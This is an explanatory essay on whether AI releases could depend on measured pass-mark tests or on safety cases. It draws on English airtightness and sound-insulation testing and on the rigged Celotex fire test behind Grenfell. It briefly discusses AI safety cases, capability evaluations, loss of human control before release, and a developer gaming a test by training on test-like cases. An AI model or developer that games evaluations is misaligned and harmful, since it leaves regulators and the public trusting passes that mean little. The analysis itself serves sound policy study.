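# Measured tests and safety cases as conditions for releasing AI systems

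## What is the difference between a measured test and a modelled safety credential?

Before a product goes on sale, a regulator can ask for two kinds of proof that it is safe. In a measured test, someone puts the finished product through a set procedure and records a number or an observed result, which must meet a standard the regulator fixed beforehand. A modelled safety credential is a certificate or claim of safety that rests mainly on calculation, simulation, extrapolation or expert judgement. Regulators approve buildings, aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors using one or both kinds of proof, and governments now have to decide which to ask of the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

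Both routes leave a gap that somebody has to fill by reasoning. A test shows what the product did on the day, under the conditions of the test, and whoever relies on the pass assumes that use will resemble those conditions. A calculation can cover events that nobody could stage, such as an earthquake under a working reactor, but its answer is only as good as the assumptions that went into it. (The word "modelled" has nothing to do with AI models here. It means that the evidence comes from a representation of the product, or from an expert's opinion of it, where a test would use the product itself.)

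### The five parts of a measured test

*Testing*, a lexicon entry from the American standards agency NIST, gives the international definition of testing as the determination of one or more characteristics of an object, according to a procedure. A thermometer reading meets that definition, but a test that decides whether a product may go on sale needs five parts: the quantity measured, the procedure, the pass mark, the sample tested and the consequence of failing.

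England's airtightness test for new homes has all five, set out in *Approved Document L* (2021), the government's guidance on energy efficiency. The quantity is air permeability, which the government's online compliance form, *Air permeability*, defines as the hourly air leakage divided by the internal area of the building's envelope. The procedure is a method published by the building services engineers' institution. The pass mark is 8.0 cubic metres per hour for each square metre of envelope at a pressure difference of 50 pascals, so a home with 250 square metres of envelope may leak up to 2,000 cubic metres an hour at that pressure. The sample is every dwelling. If a house fails, the builder must improve it and test again until it passes. The next edition, *Approved Document L Volume 1* (2026), keeps the same pass mark and takes effect for most building work on 24 March 2027, according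 to a government letter, *Amendments to Approved Documents L (Energy and greenhouse gas emissions) and F* (2026).

A measured test is weaker if any of its parts is missing. Without a set procedure, two testers can get different numbers from the same house. Without a pass mark and a consequence for missing it, the builder can ignore the result. The results from testing one house in fifty apply to the other forty-nine only if the builder made them all alike. Careful measurement can't make up for choosing the wrong quantity. For example, air permeability is a good measure of draughts but a poor measure of how securely the roof is attached.

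### Two distinctions that people run together

Whether evidence is measured or modelled is a separate question from how the regulator gets from that evidence to a decision. A regulator can use a strict pass mark or discretion with either kind. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary from which the definition of testing comes, also groups its terms for determination, the stage where testing belongs, separately from those for review, decision and attestation (the formal statement that a product conforms).

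The two questions are independent, as the rules for windows show. Under *Approved Document L*, a window in a new English home may let through at most 1.6 watts of heat per square metre for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. A manufacturer can measure this figure in a laboratory apparatus called a hot box or calculate it from the window's size and configuration. The same limit applies either way. Together, the two distinctions give four combinations, and regulators use all of them.

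| | A fixed pass mark decides | A judgement decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured evidence** | Airtightness test of a new home | Medicine trial |
| **Modelled evidence** | Calculated energy rating that must meet a target | Nuclear safety case |

The energy rating is probably the least familiar of the four. Before work starts on a new home in England, and again when it is complete, the builder must produce a calculation of its energy performance using government-approved software. The software also calculates the performance of a "notional dwelling", an imaginary house of the same size and shape with standard walls, windows and heating. It produces three figures for each house: a primary energy rate, a carbon dioxide emission rate and a fabric energy efficiency rate, which depends only on the building's shell. The real home fails if any of its figures is higher than the notional dwelling's.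 Nobody has lived in the home yet, so no energy use has been metered, but the decision leaves no more room for discretion than the airtightness test does. The regulations also define an "operational rating", based on the energy a building used while occupied, but the targets for new homes apply to the calculated figures.

The position is reversed for medicines, where much of the evidence comes from trials in patients and no single number determines the decision. *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), guidance from the American medicines regulator, the FDA, describes the assessment as an "informed judgment", made case by case, on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. A serious side effect may therefore be acceptable in a drug for an otherwise untreatable disease but not in one for healthy people. Nuclear regulation also relies on judgement, but its evidence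 is largely analytical. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors from the British nuclear regulator, the ONR, leaves them to use their "regulatory judgment" to decide whether an operator's case is adequate.

The categories are less distinct than they look in a table. When a builder in England repeats the energy calculation at completion, the measured air permeability is one of the inputs. The same measurement is therefore both checked against the limit of 8.0 cubic metres per hour per square metre and used in a model. The notional dwelling leaks only 5, so a builder who just passes the airtightness test at 8.0 has to make up the lost heat elsewhere or fail the calculation.

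### Tests inside safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes and owns the case, as ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) says of nuclear sites. A regulator or another reviewer then decides whether the argument holds. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to fields including defence, rail and tall buildings.

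That definition allows measurements. The British defence ministry's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), accepts factual, historical, analytical, test and judgmental information as evidence. For AI, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence into seven families, including empirical results, field data, expert opinion and model-based evidence. A safety case could in principle consist almost wholly of test results. It becomes a modelled safety credential when its argument depends mainly on other kinds of evidence.

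Safety cases usually mix measured tests with modelling. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an example for an imaginary AI system, with the stated objective of keeping the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The evidence includes a report on tests of the system's dangerous abilities, a report from outsiders who tried to make it misbehave, the results of consulting experts on where to set the danger thresholds, and an extrapolation of how far users might improve the system after release. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that it is sufficient. No test of an AI system produces a figure like one in ten million a year, so the developer has to argue from the test scores to that figure, and most of the modelling happens in that step.

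Safety cases also use tests as evidence, so the difference is whether the test result or the safety case decides the release. Suppose a developer measures its new system's ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the score is above the danger line. If that line is a pass mark, the developer cannot release the system until it has been changed and passes. If the score is one piece of evidence in a safety case, the developer can change the argument. Buhl and colleagues describe how a case that first claimed the system is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe can claim instead that the safeguards around it are effective, or that the system will not use its dangerous abilities.

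Much of the disagreement is about whether this freedom is a strength or a loophole. Buhl and colleagues count it as a strength, because developers can use the methods that suit a particular system and nobody has to rewrite the rules each time the technology changes. Feakins and colleagues go further and object to an earlier proposal to turn the arguments of AI safety cases into fixed standards, arguing that safety cases exist to avoid rigid rules. They compare AI systems to aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and for which firing birds at an engine is one step among many. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because it relies on engineers knowing which decisions make an aircraft safe. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous AI systems, and that regulators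 still have to build the capacity to review such arguments. Reviewers also need sound judgement and the power to reject a safety case.

A regulator can also require both, as England does for new homes. A new home must pass an airtightness test and an energy calculation, and passing one does not excuse failing the other. Under a similar rule, an AI system would have to pass certain named tests before anyone looked at the developer's wider argument.

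### Models, safeguards and release

An AI model is a computer program that a developer trains on large amounts of data. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the many numbers set during training. Buhl and colleagues, following the British government, use "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. A model is therefore at the frontier only for a time, and anyone writing a rule for frontier models has to specify whether it applies to whichever models are most advanced at the time or only to those it first covered.

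Safeguards are measures that a developer puts in or around a model to prevent harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes another, an AI assistant that monitors how customers use the system and reports suspected violations to staff. An evaluation is a measured test of an AI system's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, and how much a good result matters depends heavily on which of these it measures. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, argued in 2024 that evaluations of ability were enough to rule out certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because models then lacked the necessary abilities. It expected more capable models to need other kinds of argument and evidence. Once a model has a dangerous ability, a test of ability can only confirm the problem, so the case for release has to rest on the model's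 safeguards or behaviour.

The phrase "finished product" also needs more careful definition for AI than for houses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* says that an AI system's risks change with fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), scaffolding (added software that lets a model use tools or work through long tasks) and the setting in which people use it. Customers can make some of these changes after the sale. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues add a margin for expected improvements, including a year's progress in scaffolding and prompting, and require a new safety case once the margin is used up. A measured test would need a similar rule about how much a developer or customer may change a model before the earlier pass is no longer valid.

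Another question is when to test, since a system can be released publicly or used internally. In a public release, the developer either publishes the weights, which lets anyone download and alter the model, or keeps them and lets customers send requests to its own servers. In internal use, the developer's own staff use the model, for example to write the company's software. Buhl and colleagues' definition of deployment covers both, since it includes applying a system to real-world tasks as well as releasing it to users. They also see a role for safety cases in decisions about internal use.

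A condition of sale does not cover a model that never leaves the company. This hardly matters for a house, because nobody lives in it before it is complete. But an AI model can do useful and possibly harmful work as soon as its training ends, and the company could lose control of it before it has any customers. Feakins and colleagues similarly criticize existing work on AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment, whereas safety cases in other industries start with the design and continue until the system goes out of service. A test before release can be a sound rule, but it can come too late for some of the risks people want it to address.

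Can a regulator make the release of an AI system depend on a measured test with a pass mark fixed in advance? What would a pass establish, and what would it leave unresolved? Would such a test protect people better than a safety case does?

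## What happened when builders had to pass measured tests?

Builders in England and Wales have had to test new homes for air leaks since 2006. The larger of the two testing schemes has let researchers study its results, so they can see how an industry behaves when it has to meet a numerical limit. The rules on noise between neighbouring homes provide a comparison, because they let builders either test finished homes or use a design that has already done well in tests.

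### How the airtightness test works

The tester shuts the windows and outside doors, seals the vents and mounts a large fan in a doorway. The fan blows air into the house, or sucks it out, until the pressures indoors and outdoors differ by 50 pascals, roughly the pressure under five millimetres of water. Air is then leaking through the cracks as fast as the fan moves it, so the flow through the fan equals the leakage rate.

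A single reading would be unreliable, so the tester takes at least seven, at pressures from 20 pascals to above 50, as Love, Wingfield and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hitting the target and missing the point*, a study of British test results. The readings should follow the curve flow = C × Pⁿ, where P is the pressure difference and C and n depend on the gaps in the house. The tester uses the fitted curve to find the flow at exactly 50 pascals, then divides that flow by the area of the envelope to get the air permeability. If 1,250 cubic metres an hour leak through an envelope of 250 square metres, the air permeability is 1,250 ÷ 250 = 5.0 cubic metres an hour per square metre. All the leakage figures below are in this unit.

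Air permeability tests give approximate results. LABC's *Don't feel 'pressurised' by air permeability testing*, a guide from the body that represents council building inspectors, quotes the international standard's estimate of the error: under 10% in most cases on a calm day, and up to 20% in wind. A house with a true air permeability of 5.0 could therefore measure anywhere from 4.5 to 5.5 in still air. The test is run at 50 pascals, which makes leaks easier to measure but is higher than the pressure in a house in normal use. In terraced houses and flats, the fan can also drive air through the shared wall into the home next door. *Quantifying Inter-dwelling Air Exchanges During Fan Pressurisation Tests* reports that this doesn't happen at ordinary pressures, so the test can overstate how leaky an attached home is.

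### From guidance to a test of every home

In 2000 new British homes typically had air leakage rates of about 12 or 13, and builders had no real incentive to do better. That year the building researcher Robert Lowe and his colleagues argued for compulsory tests on a fraction of new homes. According to Love and colleagues, the reasoning was that repairing a house that failed would take about three days' labour plus materials, so builders would find it cheaper to make the house airtight from the start.

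The government's 2002 guidance set a leakage limit of 10 but let builders skip the test if they followed published construction details. Testing became compulsory in 2006 for a sample of homes on each development. *Airtightness of Buildings* (Johnston, Miles-Shenton and Bell, 2006) reports that builders who used approved details had to test one home of each type, while other builders had to test two homes or 5% of each type, whichever was more. For an untested home, the builder had to assume leakage 2 higher than the average for tested homes of the same type. That penalty seems to have encouraged testing, because about 73% of the homes built in the first half of 2016 were tested. The 2021 English guidance and the 2022 Welsh guidance extended the test to every new home and lowered the limit to 8.

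For most homes, though, the design target matters more than the legal limit. This is the planned leakage figure that the builder has to enter before work starts, because the test result feeds the energy rating. The rating calculation requires an estimate of how much air will get in during ordinary weather. Roberts, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Project summary and options for future work*, describe the most common method, which is to divide the result at 50 pascals by 20. A result of 5.0 becomes 0.25, meaning a quarter of the air in the house changes every hour. They found too little evidence to say how reliable the rule is over a heating season.

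A lower target improves the rating and lets the builder spend less elsewhere, but the finished house then has to meet it. In Love and colleagues' data from 2015 and 2016, the most common target was 5, the figure in the government's example of a house that complies, even though the legal limit was still 10. Builders in effect chose their own pass marks, and they could change them after the test. The manager of the testing scheme told Love and colleagues that builders quite commonly raised a target to match a disappointing result, which is legitimate as long as the house still passes the energy calculation.

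### What guidance achieved without a compulsory test

Johnston and colleagues, at Leeds Metropolitan University, tested 25 homes built to the 2002 guidance by five large developers. They studied the drawings, inspected the sites during construction and then ran the fan test. Only eight homes leaked less than the limit of 10, and six of those were flats, which have fewer outside doors and windows to leak. Most of the homes with steel frames or with plasterboard-lined masonry walls failed. The team concluded that following the published construction details did not guarantee that a home would meet the limit.

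The Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory, got better results from a larger sample. It tested 99 homes built under the same guidance in 2004, and 68% met the limit. Flats again did better, with 83% meeting it compared with 57% of other homes. Nearly a third of the homes still failed, although the guidance had treated them as meeting the limit. Neither study chose its homes at random, so the national failure rate could have been anywhere between their two results or outside that range.

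The Leeds team then went back to the developers. Feedback sessions with general advice seemed to have little effect, but when the researchers visited sites during construction and pointed out gaps as they appeared, ordinary builders got below 10 without significant extra cost. The researchers didn't test the other homes on those sites, but from looking at them, they doubted those homes would do as well. Builders had evidently learned to take care over the houses they knew someone would measure, which is a reason not to let a few test results stand for a whole development.

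### Results that stop just short of the target

By 2015, air tightness testing had been compulsory for nine years. Love and colleagues, at University College London, obtained 192,731 test records from the Air Tightness Testing and Measurement Association, whose members carried out 86% of tests. Removing duplicates and faulty entries left results for 144,024 homes.

The researchers expected the results to form a smooth hump for each design target, with most homes somewhat below the target and a few above it, because houses vary and builders cannot control leakage precisely. Instead, the results rose steeply towards each target, peaked just below it and then fell sharply. Among homes with a leakage target of 5, which made up 44% of the total, the peak was within 0.02 of the target. Careful building cannot explain this, because 0.02 is far smaller than the error in the test itself.

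Love and colleagues think that some builders seal gaps while the fan is running and stop when the measured leakage drops below the target. This would also explain why 88% of homes met their targets at the first recorded final test, although only 0.3% had a recorded trial run beforehand. Builders can seal gaps cheaply with a bead of mastic along the skirting boards. The test procedure permits this, though the testing association discourages it because the mastic soon fails. The procedure allows temporary tape only in special circumstances, such as a missing component. On a site in Hampshire, researchers who arrived just after a test found tape covering the gaps around a boiler and a fuse box.

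Researchers in Southampton and York retested homes shortly after the official test and measured 7% to 66% more air leakage. In a Belgian trial, different testers measuring the same building disagreed by no more than 7%, so differences between testers would not account for most of that increase. Some of it may be due to fresh mastic sealant coming away.

Love and colleagues also checked for invented results by recalculating each home's figure from the underlying readings. They found a significant mismatch in only about 5% of tests, which they did not regard as evidence of widespread falsification. The check would have missed a tester who made up consistent readings. Still, sealing is enough to explain the pattern, and Powell's (2017) summary of the study for a general audience, *'Hitting the target and missing the point'*, called it gaming.

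If the targets cause the bunching, it should disappear where nobody has a target. Roberts, Rossi and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Airtightness retrofit and construction practices, unintended consequences, and ventilation practices*, a report for the British government, using tests of 5,125 existing homes, which do not have to meet any limit. The results formed a single peak between 7 and 8 and fell away steadily on both sides. The comparison is imperfect because these homes were mostly older and the testers used a different method, a brief pulse of compressed air. But French researchers found the same sharp cut-off in 65,000 new homes in France, where builders also have to pass.

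The same pattern appears outside building. Love and colleagues mention scores clustering just above the grade boundaries in New York schools that marked their own pupils' exams, and British ambulance services' recorded response times clustering at the eight-minute target. They cite the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". An AI developer could produce a similar effect by training a model on cases like those in the test.

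### Homes became more airtight anyway

The bunching shows that builders sealed some homes at the last minute, but not how many, or how leaky the homes were before. Crawley, Biddulph and colleagues (2019) tried to estimate both from the same data in *Inferring the as-built air permeability of new UK dwellings*. They built a statistical model of the testing process, including the chance that a builder seals a home that is about to fail, and looked for the original leakage levels that would best explain the recorded results. They estimated that 39% of the homes aiming for one of the five most common targets had sealing work done at the time of the test.

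The most common leakage before any last-minute sealing for the test was an estimated 4.38, down from about 8 in tests made just before the 2006 rule. Last-minute sealing therefore can't account for the improvement. Builders were making tighter homes, even though many were also gaming the test.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from testing. The energy rules became stricter over the same period, and no comparable group of builders went untested. The 39% is a modelled estimate that depends on Crawley and colleagues having described the testers' behaviour correctly. It would be wrong to credit the test alone, but the Leeds results make it hard to believe that guidance would have achieved the same improvement.

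A finding by Roberts, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Baseline airtightness of the GB housing stock*, seems to contradict this. When they weighted the 5,125 tests of existing homes to represent the whole country, homes built since 1990 were the leakiest age group on average. But that group includes homes built in the 16 years before tests became compulsory, and leakage varied so much within every age group that the averages are weak evidence about the effect of any one rule. Ageing may also contribute. Phillips, Rogers and Smith (2010), in *Ageing and airtightness*, retested 23 new homes one to three years after completion. All had started below 4. Fifteen had become leakier, by 1.5 on average, and eight had become tighter, by 0.63.

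The compulsory test therefore improved the average home more than it improved the reliability of any single certificate. A housing ministry can accept this because it wants to cut the nation's heating bill, and one draughty house does little harm. A government testing AI models would need to be able to trust each pass, because there are few frontier models and each can reach millions of people.

Builders who failed could seal leaks with mastic and tape, which cost less than either better construction or repairs to the main air barrier, the continuous layer that keeps air in. In 2000, Lowe and his colleagues had wrongly assumed that these builders would have to make the expensive repairs. A pass mark improves a product only if improving it is the easiest way to pass. Reporting rules can also undermine a test. Under the sampling system, a recorded failure meant that the builder had to test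 more homes, which gave builders a reason not to record failures.

Love and colleagues suggest testing earlier, while workers can still reach the air barrier, and checking the testers on site. In 2017 the British scheme's audits mainly checked whether testers were competent, not whether they had followed the procedure on a given day. Flanders was planning to check a random 10% of tests. Testers would learn of the check only on arrival at the site.

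### Designed and measured energy performance

Airtightness is only one part of a home's energy performance, and the regulator receives most of the rest as calculations rather than measurements. Gupta and Kotopouleas compared designs with measurements for 188 low-energy British homes in *Magnitude and extent of building fabric thermal performance gap*. The homes came from a government research programme that ran from 2010 to 2014, and fifty of them followed Passivhaus, a strict voluntary standard for homes that need very little heating.

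The Passivhaus homes leaked only slightly more than their designers had intended. Gupta and Kotopouleas estimated that other homes with a design target of 5 or less had a 78% chance of missing it. They also found that the gap between designed and measured leakage grew by 0.8 for every reduction of 1 in the design figure, so a home designed to be tighter by 1 was only about 0.2 tighter on average. By contrast, 88% of homes met their targets at the first official test. The samples differ, and low-energy homes have more ambitious targets, but the people measuring the research homes also had less reason to want a pass.

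Researchers measure a whole house's heat loss with a co-heating test. They use electric heaters to keep the empty house at a steady 25°C for one to three weeks, then plot each day's electricity use against the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. The slope of the line is the heat loss per degree. One earlier study reviewed by Gupta and Kotopouleas found that six timber-framed homes lost 54% more heat than predicted, and another found gaps of 12% to 15% in two detached houses. The homes in Gupta and Kotopouleas's own study came from projects they describe as exemplary by industry standards, so there is little reason to expect ordinary homes to do better.

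Measured air leakage correlated with measured heating energy in the Passivhaus homes but not in the others, where residents' habits, heating systems and other building faults could all affect energy use. An accurate airtightness test can therefore be a poor guide to heating use, which the government ultimately wants to reduce.

Replacing an estimate with a measurement can reverse a decision. In *Project summary and options for future work*, Roberts and colleagues tested a computer model of one existing house against England's rule on overheating. The house complied when they used an estimate of the outside air flowing in through its cracks, but failed when they used the lower flow that researchers had measured there, because less cool air was getting in. The rule applies only to new homes, so the result didn't affect a real approval, but a new home could pass in the same way and then overheat.

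England's latest rules do not close the gap between calculation and measurement. MHCLG's *The Future Homes and Buildings Standards* (2026), the housing ministry's response to a consultation, keeps the three calculated measures that new homes must already meet. Builders will use an updated version of the existing software or, once the government approves it, a new program called the Home Energy Model. Those who use the new program can choose to report the energy the home is expected to draw as well. The ministry promises a call for evidence on the gap and says it will consider research.

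The 2026 edition of *Approved Document L* has a section on inspecting and testing heat pumps, but the ministry's summary of its changes lists no compulsory measurement of a finished home's total heat loss or energy use. Elmhurst Energy's *MHCLG release the Future Homes Standard* gives the air leakage of the imaginary home used for comparison as 4 under the option the ministry chose, down from 5. Builders will probably respond by lowering their design targets, and more homes would then have to meet a difficult target when tested.

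Gupta and Kotopouleas wanted the regulations to require measurements on finished homes. The practical objection is that some of these measurements take a long time. A fan test for airtightness takes one visit, but a co-heating test, which measures the heat loss of the whole house, keeps it empty for weeks. Regulators tend to measure what they can measure quickly, so they may test one part of a home's performance and rely on a model to estimate the rest.

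### Sound insulation and Robust Details

Builders of flats and attached houses must also show that the walls and floors between homes block enough noise. To test a wall, a technician plays loud noise through a loudspeaker on one side, measures the sound level on both sides and adjusts the difference for the acoustics of the room on the other side. In England, the adjusted difference must be at least 45 decibels for a wall between newly built homes. Floors also undergo a second test, in which a machine taps on the floor while the technician measures the noise in the room below.

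A builder can comply by having a sample of the finished homes tested, about one in ten of each type. The alternative is to register the homes with a scheme called Robust Details and build the walls and floors to one of its approved designs, in which case the homes need no routine test before completion. (The scheme has no connection with the construction details for heat and air leakage that disappointed the Leeds team, although the government called those "robust" as well.)

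Robust Details Limited, the company that runs the scheme, admits a design only after about 30 sound tests in real buildings. The results have to beat the legal standard by a margin, which leaves room for poorer workmanship on later sites. Its inspectors then make spot checks at some of the registered sites, including sound tests on finished homes. The company reports that more than 98% of the homes it tests meet the legal standard.

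The 98% pass rate for the sound-insulation designs is much better than the record of the 2002 airtightness details. Plausible reasons are that the designs had to work in finished buildings before anyone could rely on them, they have a safety margin, and somebody still checks. Cheating is probably harder too, since a builder can't temporarily make a party wall heavier for a test. But the 98% figure comes from the company that approves the designs and collects a fee for each home registered. A pass rate also doesn't show how far each result was from its target. The 88% pass rate in the airtightness data looked good, and outside researchers discovered the sealing only when they could see those distances.

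An approved design saves testing because each new home is supposed to be a copy of the homes that passed. This is easier with AI models in one respect, because every copy of a model has the same weights, while builders can make mistakes on individual homes. But the copies start to differ when customers add tools, instructions and further training. Buildings carry a similar risk that the installed product differs from the one tested, as happened with fire-tested cladding.

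## What happened when fire safety was approved by desktop study or by a rigged test?

In June 2017 a fire spread up the new cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, described in detail how manufacturers had tested the materials and what the testing laboratory knew. By then the government had restricted desktop studies, which are written predictions of how an untested product would perform in a fire test.

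### Two ways to get a wall approved

England's building regulations require outer walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, but give no figure for what is adequate. Official guidance, Approved Document B, provides the detail. MHCLG's *Government Response to the Consultation on Amendments to Statutory Guidance* (2018) describes the two routes open to builders before December 2018. They could use components, such as insulation and filler, that each met a combustibility standard, or they could show that the complete wall, tested as an installed system, resisted the spread of fire.

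The component route relied on small laboratory tests. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, lightweight insulation counted as "of limited combustibility" if a sample in a furnace flamed for no more than ten seconds and the temperature rose by no more than 35°C at the sample and 25°C in the furnace. Makers of cladding panels used a rating called Class 0 instead. A product could earn it through two tests, one of which measured how far flames spread along its surface in ten minutes.

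The guidance also gave Class 0 to a composite product whose "surface" was of limited combustibility. It did not define "surface", so on one reading the material underneath didn't matter. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes a panel that did well enough in 1997 to rate as Class 0, although it had 3 millimetres of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminium. An accurate test of the panel's face could still miss the danger in its core. Panels of the same general type were the main reason the fire at Grenfell spread so fast.

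The whole-wall route used a much larger test, BS 8414, which entered the guidance in 2005, according to Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested*. Technicians build a tall mock-up of the wall with its insulation, panels, fixings and cavity barriers (strips that stop fire running up the gap behind the panels). They light a fire at the foot to simulate flames breaking out of a window, and record temperatures further up. The pass criteria are in a separate document, BR 135. A wall fails if the temperature at level 2, an upper row of sensors, exceeds 600°C, or if flames go over the top of the rig during the 30-minute test.

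A pass applies only to the exact wall tested, down to the type of rivet and the gaps between the panels, because the parts of a burning wall affect one another. If a panel cracks, for example, flames can get round the cavity barrier behind it.

### Predicting a test instead of running one

Few builders want exactly the wall that somebody else has tested. They may prefer a different panel, thicker insulation or a cheaper fixing, and under the strict rule each change needs a new test. Builders could avoid the new test with a desktop study, in which an assessor compared the proposed wall with those in earlier tests and judged from the results whether it would have passed too.

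Suppose a wall has passed a fire test with 50 millimetres of insulation and again with 150. An assessor who concludes that it would also pass with 100 is interpolating between the two results. Applying the results to a different make of panel is extrapolation, and the assessor needs some reason to think the new panel would behave like the old one. MHCLG accepted both methods in principle, provided that they started from relevant test data and were not mere estimates.

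Judith Hackitt, who led the government's review of fire safety after Grenfell, reported concerns that desktop studies of cladding lacked supporting test data and that some of the people writing them were not competent. The guidance had not required a study to list the tests it relied on, so a building inspector could receive a conclusion with no way to check it. Even when every test behind it is sound, a desktop study is modelled evidence, and the modelling is least reliable when a builder changes a part that affects the others. One building inspector who answered the government's consultation sensibly suggested that a desktop study might justify a change of colour but not a change to a principal component.

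### How Celotex passed

Celotex, an insulation manufacturer, wanted to sell a plastic foam for tall buildings and needed a BS 8414 pass to do so. It hired the Building Research Establishment (BRE), the former government laboratory, to run the test. On 14 February 2014 the BRE burned a wall containing the foam behind cement-fibre panels 8 millimetres thick. Flames went over the top of the rig after 26 minutes, and the wall failed the test.

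Celotex's staff then redesigned the wall, thickening most of the panels to 12 millimetres and narrowing the gaps between them. They also added non-combustible 6-millimetre magnesium oxide boards beside the level 2 sensors, where the temperature had to stay below 600°C, and at the top of the rig, where flames had escaped. They covered these boards with thinner 8-millimetre panels so that the outer surface would look nearly continuous. The new wall passed on 2 May 2014.

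The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that Celotex had deliberately manipulated the design to pass the test and then hidden the boards from its customers. The BRE's test report did not mention the boards, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 25*. Drawings that Celotex commissioned after the test also left them out. Buyers therefore had a certificate for a wall that nobody intended to build, and they could not have discovered this from the documents.

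Phil Clark, the BRE officer in charge, denied knowing about the boards, but the Inquiry didn't believe him. Clark had signed for panels of both thicknesses, and the thinner ones made sense only if something lay behind them. The thinner panels were a different colour, so the rig had a conspicuous red band where the boards were. The contractor who built it had not been told to hide anything, and the rig stood for 17 days after the test. Clark's head camera recorded him remarking that the flames had died down "now that the board is there".

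The Inquiry found no evidence that Clark stood to gain personally. It blamed the BRE's weak internal controls and its closeness to its paying customers, which had grown over many years. The procedures required the officer to compare the drawings with the finished rig and ask for new drawings if they differed. The BRE produced no checklist for the May test, and Clark said staff didn't normally use checklists.

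Celotex improved only the test sample, whereas builders who sealed leaks during an airtightness test at least improved the house they were selling, if only for a while. The temperature readings may have been correct, and tighter limits or better sensors would not have helped. Someone independent needed to check that the tested wall matched the one being sold, and buyers needed a full description of the tested wall along with the result.

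The two tests are also evidence against relying on desktop studies. Changes to panel thickness, gaps and a few boards turned a failure into a pass within three months. Celotex made the changes together, so the results cannot show which of them mattered. One of its employees recalled Clark saying that the wall would have passed without the boards. An assessor using such results to predict how a new combination of materials would perform would have had very little evidence.

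### One pass, many walls

Celotex had a commercial example to follow in Kingspan, a rival manufacturer. Inside Housing reported that Celotex's market research had found Kingspan using a BS 8414 pass to sell insulation for a wide variety of cladding systems. The pass applied only to the one complete wall that was tested, which included the insulation. Kingspan extended the result to other walls without even the reasoning that a desktop study is supposed to supply.

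The Grenfell Tower Inquiry investigated Kingspan although the tower contained little of the company's K15 insulation. It found that Kingspan's testing and marketing of K15 had created conditions that encouraged unethical practices among suppliers of insulation for tall buildings. The national regulator for construction products, which the government set up in 2021, has since prevented the supply of certain Kingspan products, as MHCLG's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) notes.

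### What the builders relied on at Grenfell

At Grenfell, the builders had a product certificate for the cladding panels, the kind of evidence used on the component route, rather than a desktop study approving the wall. The British Board of Agrément, a commercial certification body, had issued the certificate in 2008 for Reynobond 55 PE, the French company Arconic's aluminium panel with a polyethylene core. On 23 April 2014 Arconic sent the certificate to Harley, the cladding contractor, to support the use of the panels on the tower. Harley passed it to the main contractor and the architects.

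Celotex's foam, used behind the panels, could not meet the component standard, so it needed a whole-wall test. Celotex had passed such a test, but on a wall with cement-fibre panels and hidden boards, so the result did not apply to a wall with Arconic's panels. The contractors had a certificate for one component and a marketing claim for the other, but no valid test of the two together. The Inquiry found that the finished wall broke the regulations because it did not adequately resist the spread of fire.

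Arconic knew that some of its evidence did not match its products. In July 2006 its British sales representative emailed senior colleagues that the company had given customers certificates for products other than the ones they were buying, to see whether that would satisfy them. Arconic had also commissioned European fire tests on Reynobond 55 PE in 2004. The laboratory tested the panel in two forms because the fixing can affect how a panel burns. One was riveted flat to a frame, and the other, the form used at Grenfell, was folded into a "cassette" and hung on rails. The Inquiry concluded that the results had made clear to Arconic how the panel would react to fire.

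Arconic disputes the findings. In a statement quoted in Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report*, it said that the panel was safe to use as a building material, that its test reports were publicly available and that it had misled nobody.

### The warning of 2001

The government had known about the danger of such panels for much longer. In the summer of 2001 it paid the BRE to burn a mock wall of polyethylene-cored aluminium panels on a rig nine metres high. Flames reached 20 metres within about five minutes, and staff had to stop the test, according to Inside Housing's *Catastrophic fire test in 2002 meant government should have had no doubt*. Sarah Colwell of the BRE told the inquiry that the laboratory had passed on the results to "alert and identify" the problem, as The National's *Grenfell inquiry similar cladding failed fire safety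 test 16 years before tragedy* (2022) reported.

Officials received the results in September 2002 and issued no warning. The public learned of the test only when journalists revealed it, a year before the BRE confirmed the details to the inquiry, according to BBC's *Grenfell Tower*. Unlike the Celotex test, this one was not rigged, and its result was clear. But it was a research test, so no approval depended on it. The panels stayed on the market, and manufacturers could keep selling them on the basis of other, smaller tests. If passing the 2001 test had been a condition of sale, the panels could not have reached Grenfell in that form.

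### The ban of December 2018

Hackitt recommended restricting desktop studies to cases with enough relevant test evidence and a competent author. Of the 188 people and organisations that answered MHCLG's question on this, 159 agreed. Fewer supported prohibiting desktop studies for walls subject to BS 8414, with 59 of 183 in favour and 88 against. Many respondents were manufacturers, trade associations and designers with a commercial interest in the answer, so the figures are a poor guide to what would have been safest.

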